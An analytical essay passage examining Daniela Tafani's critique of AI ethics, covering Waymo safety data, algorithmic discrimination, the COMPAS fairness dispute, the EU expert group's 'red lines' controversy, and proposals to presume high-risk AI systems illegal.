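Tafani repeated the figures on 20 November 2022 on the Nexa Center mailing list, in a thread about whether self-driving cars would ever arrive. Davide Lamanna, another participant, had written that it made little difference to him whether a person or an AI killed him on the road. Cars kill about 1.35 million people a year, and he would welcome automated driving if it lowered the total, even if he were among the dead. He also observed that in a dilemma involving a child and an oncoming lorry, human drivers would react differently from one another, but all cars with the same program would make the same choice.

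In her reply to Lamanna (2022), Tafani dealt mainly with the dilemma. She said that if she were building a house between a supermarket and a nursery school, and the engineer asked which of them it should fall on if it collapsed, she would look for another engineer. She did not dispute that fewer deaths would be good, but she predicted that self-driving cars would appear only on dedicated roads, where they would need no common sense.

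Lamanna's welcome depended on a number that is now available for one company, Waymo. Waymo began as Google's self-driving project and runs taxis without drivers on public streets in several American cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The study counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

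Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the roughly 65 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference (9 against an expected 13) was not statistically significant.

These results do not cover other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Mapping makes a street easier for the car, but it must still deal with pedestrians and cyclists. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. So the prediction about dedicated roads was wrong, and so was the claim that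 city driving needs AGI, since Waymo's taxis do it without general intelligence. Tafani's opinion of the trolley problem has held up better, since the record that matters is how rarely the cars hit anyone.

### Treating people as members of groups

Another of Tafani's arguments does not depend on how intelligent machines are. A machine-learning model treats people according to the groups they fall into, and any regularity in the data can define a group. A borrower may pay a very high interest rate because he buys the same brand of beer as people who failed to repay their loans. A job applicant may lose his chance because video-interview software rates him as much less conscientious when he wears glasses. Anti-discrimination laws do not cover such groups, because no lawmaker imagined that anyone would discriminate so senselessly. Engineers who remove a bias against one known group leave in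 place the biases against groups that nobody has thought of.

Tafani traces the problem to what the computer scientist Nello Cristianini calls "ethical debt". Developers took shortcuts by relying on correlations, collecting data from wherever they could find it, and recording what users clicked on instead of asking what they wanted. This made machine learning quick and cheap to develop, and Tafani holds that no later technical repair can fix the resulting problems. She distinguishes such systems from an automatic soap dispenser that does not work for black people, which is simply a faulty machine that the manufacturer should take off the market.

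*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a harmful shortcut in a program for estimating health risks, which used spending on a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. People who have trouble getting care spend less on it, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Even an accurate forecast of spending would have been the wrong basis for deciding who needed help.

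The comparison with astrology nevertheless goes too far. A lender with a sound model may know that about 20 of every 100 applicants with a certain score will default, which it could not learn from a horoscope. It does not know which 20, so if it rejects all 100, it turns away about 80 people who would have repaid. That is a good reason to worry about such decisions, but it assumes that the statistics are accurate.

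The argument about groups is also too broad, because every general rule treats people as members of a class. A voting age excludes some mature 17-year-olds, and a bank clerk who asks for payslips is sorting applicants too. Tafani would accept models with explicit criteria that people can inspect, and those also put people into groups. Her objection must therefore be to grounds that are irrelevant to the decision, or that the person cannot discover and contest. The borrower judged by choice of beer has this complaint, but an applicant whose bank refuses a loan because of unpaid debts, and says so, does not.

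Fairness research offers some support for her view that justice is not a technical matter. Ratti describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, argued that it was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in each racial group. The news organisation ProPublica thought its errors should also fall equally on each group.

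The two demands can conflict. Suppose a program labels people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk. The program labels 50 people high risk in group A and 25 in group B. In group A, 60 people never reoffend, and 20 of them were labeled high risk. In group B, 70 never reoffend, and 10 of them were labeled high risk. The labels are equally reliable in both groups, but people who never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk in group A (33% against 14%). When labels are equally reliable for groups that reoffend at different rates, these error rates always differ, unless the program never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

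### Does a fair tool have to understand fairness?

In the COMPAS dispute, however, people argued about fairness, and the software did not need to understand it. This is a difficulty for Tafani's fifth premise, that describing AI ethics as fairness or alignment does not change the conditions under which it is possible. She states this premise only in a footnote and gives no argument for it.

A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law without understanding the law, because legislators chose the speed and engineers set the device. A bank can likewise stop its model from using customers' shopping data, or check how often the model wrongly refuses people from different groups. The bank or the regulator makes the moral judgement, and the program only has to stay within the limits. Tafani's soap dispenser is a similar case, since she herself says that making it work properly does not require AGI.

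This reply works best where people can state the limit in advance. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot may want it to avoid causing harm, but they cannot list every request that might be harmful, so the model has to apply the idea to cases they never considered, which is much closer to judgement. Tafani's premise is therefore mistaken about a rule for a loan model but more plausible about aligning a system that acts on its own.

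Ratti's classification of the field helps to explain what went wrong, because none of its three categories requires the machine to be a moral agent. "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does and how people use it with moral and political commitments that exist independently of it. "Ethics in AI" tries to build given commitments into the system through its data, training and design, and includes work on fairness and alignment. "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and a shared practice, such as medicine or education, change each other.

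Ratti thinks that many attacks on AI ethics fail because the critic judges one kind of work by the aims of another. For instance, critics complain that ethical principles are too abstract to apply, but principles are meant to guide a community, like a constitution, and leave it to work out the detailed rules. Tafani makes this complaint about company guidelines. She also faults fairness research for not asking whether anyone should use the system at all, which Ratti would class as a question for "ethics and AI". She has a good answer to Ratti's objection, though, because her main charge is that companies present "ethics in AI" as the whole subject, and his scheme makes that charge easier to state.

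The charge of ethics washing does not need the AGI premise either. A firm could advertise its model's fairness to head off a law even if the model were perfectly fair, and a firm might sincerely try to improve a model that can never be fair. Tafani does not separate a firm's motives from whether its model can be fair when she says that, without AGI, fairness and alignment can be nothing more than cargo cult ethics and ethics washing. The premise lets her argue that research which cannot succeed must serve some other purpose, without showing this case by case. But people also pursue impossible aims in good faith, and an argument that depends on what machines cannot do gets weaker as they improve.

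A week after the exchange with Lamanna, Tafani wrote to the same mailing list with a version of the argument that does not depend on whether machines can think. If a system in a particular use violates legally protected rights, she wrote, the law must prohibit that use. Alternatively, the law could treat the use as illegal until the company proves otherwise, as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed. A company selling software that scores job applicants from videos would then have to show that the software did no unlawful harm, and Waymo could offer its crash record as evidence.

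## How was the essay received in Italy, and what did Tafani propose next?

Tafani (2022) announced the essay on the Nexa Center mailing list on 14 October. The page where she published it has six comments: two on the trolley problem, two on the political conclusion, one on magical thinking and one on the opening. There are none on the parts about cultural capture and algorithmic fairness, which contain most of her case against the companies. On the mailing list, a member signing as rob praised the essay as a compendium of references and a high-level critique of the mythology around AI, and found the pages on magical thinking especially interesting.

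The first serious disagreement came on 23 October from Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, in the thread *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022). Attardi agreed with Tafani that algorithmic decisions are a political issue, and he thought talk of ethics suits the corporations because it distracts from their economic dominance. But unlike her, he mainly blamed the experts whom the European Commission had chosen as advisers and the people behind the AI Act for turning the issue into an ethical one. He called the Act idiotic. It would create a regulator in every country and a certification process that, he said, would burden small firms according to the document itself. He objected that the EU was spending money to slow down a technology it should have been learning to master, while spending tiny sums on AI research.

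Tafani conceded that the experts were partly responsible, but asked whether this wasn't a classic case of regulatory capture. She said that other experts, who had reached senior positions through "sliding doors", had politely invited them to frame the subject this way. She added that the abuse of ethics to escape regulation was working very well for the moment.

That was an odd thing to tell someone complaining about a regulation. The Commission had proposed the AI Act eighteen months earlier, and capture explains a missing or weak law better than one a critic finds too burdensome. Tafani could have made more of Attardi's remark about small firms, since costly certification is the kind of moderate regulation that, according to Ochigame, large companies may prefer.

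Attardi thanked Tafani for the evidence she sent, which he had seen before but couldn't find again. He feared that experts often prefer pleasing their funders to taking an independent and critical position. He had come to believe that a kind of capture was happening, but that the Commission was doing the capturing.

### Metzinger's red lines

Tafani's evidence came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) that wrote the EU guidelines. In an April 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

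In the passage that Tafani quoted, Metzinger recalled that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent many months drawing up "red lines", principles about what nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked Metzinger whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. According to Metzinger, the group deleted three of the lines and weakened the rest, and the published text referred only to "critical concerns".

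Stefano Quintarelli, another member of the group, had answered Metzinger on the Nexa list in 2019, as soon as somebody posted the article there. He called many of Metzinger's statements plainly false and offensive, but mostly defended the group's procedure. He said the group had worked by consent and voted only once, on a minor point. Any member could have registered a dissenting opinion, or declined to sign and gone on working, but nobody, including Metzinger, had done either. Quintarelli also said that Metzinger had raised none of these criticisms inside the group, had broken its rule of confidentiality, and had once turned up with a film crew.

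Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome, then asked whether the group had removed first one phrase and then the other, as Metzinger said. Quintarelli did not deny it. He remembered that members had chosen the wording by consent from several options, that nobody had recorded a dissent, and that the discussion had lasted a few minutes. He said the same group once spent two hours changing "must" to "should", so its members knew how much a single word could matter. Quintarelli and Metzinger disagree less about what happened than about whether it was pressure or ordinary drafting.

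In his October 2022 reply to Tafani, Quintarelli gave a new account of what the group had cut. He remembered Metzinger's red lines as concerning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the creation of conscious machines. The group had written two pages on these subjects. Nearly all the members took them about as seriously as chemtrails, the conspiracy theory about aircraft trails, but they feared critics would accuse them of ignoring fundamental questions for humanity if they said nothing. They cut the pages, with only a couple of members against, and added a footnote. Quintarelli spent a Saturday morning consulting colleagues so that the footnote would call such ideas "unrealistic" instead of "science fiction".

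He also rejected the charge of capture. The members were unpaid, came from consumer organisations, universities, industry and politics, and organised their own work. They had changed their brief from "trusted AI" to "trustworthy AI" and had included autonomous weapons, although defence lay outside the Commission's remit. Politicians had then adopted only a small part of the group's recommendations.

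Some of this misses Tafani's point. Members the Commission does not pay may still have employers with an interest in the outcome, and cultural capture, as she defines it, does not require payment. The cut pages may account for some of the three lines that Metzinger says the group deleted, and they fit his item about AI beyond human control. But he also listed autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, which have nothing to do with superintelligence. Both men may be right about weapons, since the group could have replaced a paragraph forbidding them with one expressing concern. The AI Act does now ban social scoring.

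Metzinger is also an awkward source for Tafani to rely on, because they disagree about long-term risks. He complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", while her essay compares longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly to us, to a pickpocket who points into the distance while taking a wallet. By her own standard, the group was right to cut the pages on superintelligence, and the footnote is consistent with her views. She is much closer to Quintarelli on this subject. Her essay cites with approval his proposal to rename AI "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, since nobody would ask whether a salami has feelings.

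Tafani can still rely on Metzinger's account of who pressed for the changes, even if she disagrees with his views. But if the members mainly removed what she considers science fiction, the episode provides little evidence about whether industry used the guidelines to prevent legal regulation in hiring, credit or policing.

### Law in place of ethics

In the essay, Tafani proposes refusing automated decisions about people's lives. She also quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who wants the people who bear the risks of these systems to decide whether and how anyone uses them. The two proposals differ, because those people might accept a system that Tafani would refuse on their behalf.

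Tafani cites in support a June 2021 ruling of the Lazio Regional Administrative Court, which she calls historic. The court held that using computer procedures is no reason to evade the basic principles of the legal system, which sets a condition on automation without forbidding it. The court had gone further in a May 2019 ruling, reproduced in La Nuova Procedura Civile (2019), where it said that an algorithm can never secure the guarantees in Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure, such as a citizen's right to take part in the procedure and have access to it. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, partly disagreed.

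Italian law has since come to accept such systems. Alberti, in *Il procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* ("The algorithmic recruitment procedure"), explains that the law allows algorithms in routine procedures where an office handles many applications on the basis of verifiable facts, provided an official remains responsible and corrects the errors. Her example is the program that assigns supply teachers to state schools. Teachers must name the schools they would accept before they know where the vacancies will be. The program works down the ranking, and if it reaches a teacher when none of her chosen schools has a post, it treats her as having withdrawn. When a post at one of those schools opens later, the program starts from below the last person it dealt with, so a colleague with fewer points may get it.

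Judges have upheld this, reasoning that the public has an interest in filling posts quickly. Alberti considers such results unreasonable and argues that the official in charge should be free to depart from them.

The case is difficult for Tafani because the program applies explicit rules, which she recommends in place of machine learning. Rejecting machine learning would therefore not protect the teacher who lost the post, though the more modest principle in the 2021 ruling might. Alberti's solution also relies on human oversight, which Tafani distrusts. She thinks a person who supervises a fast and opaque system will be little more than a scapegoat when it fails. That is plausible for a driver with a second to react, but less so for an official who can compare two teachers' points.

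In late November 2022 discussion on the list turned to Luke Munn's article "The uselessness of AI ethics", published that summer. Tafani accepted his criticism, which she thought had become widespread since Wagner's chapter, but she was less convinced by his alternative. By her summary, Munn would replace the concept of ethics with that of justice, to take account of the societies that supply the data and use the systems, and he ends with the usual request for transparency and attention to minorities. She preferred to bring in the law, which she called the "stone guest", after the statue that comes to dinner in the story of Don Juan. She wrote that even if engineers could remove every bias, this would not bring justice within a system that reduces social questions to surveillance, control and computation.

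The law she had in mind follows the proposal Pasquale made with another legal scholar, Gianclaudio Malgieri. In *Automaticamente illegali* ("Automatically illegal"), published the same month, Tafani first rejects the usual safeguards. She argues that machine learning systems work too fast and on too large a scale for any human to supervise. Transparency or complete reliability might make up for that, but the systems are opaque and prone to enormous mistakes. She concludes that the law should presume a high-risk AI system is illegal. Before selling it, the company would have to prove that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes are legitimate.

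A presumption of illegality differs from the right to an explanation, on which many reformers had relied. A company that has to explain a decision describes how its system reached it, and can hide behind trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and technical complexity. Under a presumption of illegality, the company must instead justify its practice. A bank would have to show that it is entitled to turn people down in this way, and would lose the case if it failed. Drug makers must similarly show that a drug is safe and effective before they may sell it.

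The proposal is more flexible than the essay, and it isn't clear how much of that flexibility Tafani wants. She holds that decisions based on machine learning are inherently discriminatory. If so, no company could meet the burden of proof, and the presumption would amount to a ban. If some companies could meet it, her claim is too strong. The proposal's effect would also depend on what counts as inaccurate, because a model that makes many mistakes may still make fewer than the clerk it replaces. Tafani ends by saying that individual rights may not prevail, but that the proposal at least calls things by their proper names.

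### From moral machines to the rule of law

In May 2023, Tafani presented a sequel to the essay at Nexa Center's *106° Nexa Lunch Seminar* (2023). *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* ("'Ethics' as a decoy") makes the essay's charge against universities in harsher terms. She writes that companies buy research on AI ethics as they buy advertising, and that universities have the role, and the autonomy, of a megaphone. She also notes that criticism of AI ethics had worked so well that many people had moved on to what Bietti calls ethics bashing.

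Tafani now criticises "predictive optimisation", which means making decisions about people based on forecasts of what each will do. A court may use such a forecast to decide whether to release a defendant, and a school may use one to predict which pupils will drop out. She no longer argues from general intelligence or asks what a machine would need to judge morally, and she grants that machine learning has made real and rapid progress at tasks such as generating text and recognising faces.

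She still compares these forecasts to astrology, but she adds an argument that would hold even if they were accurate. A young offender is more likely than an old one to reoffend, if only because he has more years left. Nobody thinks this is a good reason to keep him in prison. The same is true of his place of birth, which may help predict reoffending although he is not responsible for it. A machine learning system will use both facts, mixed with many others, and nobody will be able to separate them. This is a better argument than the 2022 essay's argument about the borrower and his brand of beer, because it does not depend on the correlation being silly.

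Even so, some of the new examples are silly. One American system for estimating overdose risk led to patients being refused opioids they needed because vets had prescribed similar drugs for their dogs. The prescriptions were in the owners' names, as is usual.

Alongside Pasquale and Malgieri's presumption, Tafani reports a stricter proposal from the computer scientist Angelina Wang and colleagues to ban predictive optimisation outright where the consequences for people are serious. Some researchers would rather hold a lottery among everyone eligible when an office must allocate something scarce and cannot use a simple calculation with relevant, explicit criteria. Tafani would also treat claims that predictive optimisation works as misleading advertising. The remedy is about as severe as it was in 2022 but better justified.

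She also became more willing to name Luciano Floridi as an opponent. The 2022 essay mocks slogans about "the green and the blue", his phrase for joining environmental and digital policy, without naming him as their source, and even cites him for comparing a language model to a typewriter. In the sequel's footnotes, she names him as a defender of "ethics as a service", a believer in the central role of design, and the source of "faultless responsibility", the idea that responsibility for harm can be spread across many people without any of them being at fault. Tafani thinks this idea helps companies escape responsibility. In *Automaticamente illegali* she had already observed that those who would share responsibility with users and victims do not propose to share the profits.

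Her next papers move further towards political theory. *Intelligenza artificiale e impostura* ("Artificial intelligence and imposture"; Tafani, 2023) restates the argument about magic and power for the journal *Filosofia politica*. The subtitle of *Do AI systems have politics?* (Tafani, 2023) describes predictive optimisation as a move away from the rule of law, liberalism and democracy. Tafani had first criticised companies that misuse ethics, and she now also criticised public authorities that govern by forecast.

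She also took the argument to audiences outside philosophy, including the Christian workers' association ACLI. Her slides for a talk in July 2023, *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence and cultural capture"), list two fallacies: believing that anything called AI works, and taking examples from the future or from science fiction. By September, in the slides for *Etica* (2023), she had added the fallacy of the first step, which she had taken from Dreyfus in the 2022 essay.

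In July 2024, a month after the EU adopted the AI Act, Tafani published *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Big Tech and the story of artificial intelligence"), which was again about cultural capture. Her description of the technology changed least. The slides for *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di IA* (2024) ("The political properties of AI systems") repeat the three habits of magical thinking almost word for word. In *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The unsustainability of artificial intelligence"), in May 2025, she still told her audience that every AI system in use was "narrow", able to perform only one or a few specific tasks. She took this from a 2019 book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. By 2025 a single language model could translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract, so the definition no longer fitted the systems that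 most of her listeners would have used.
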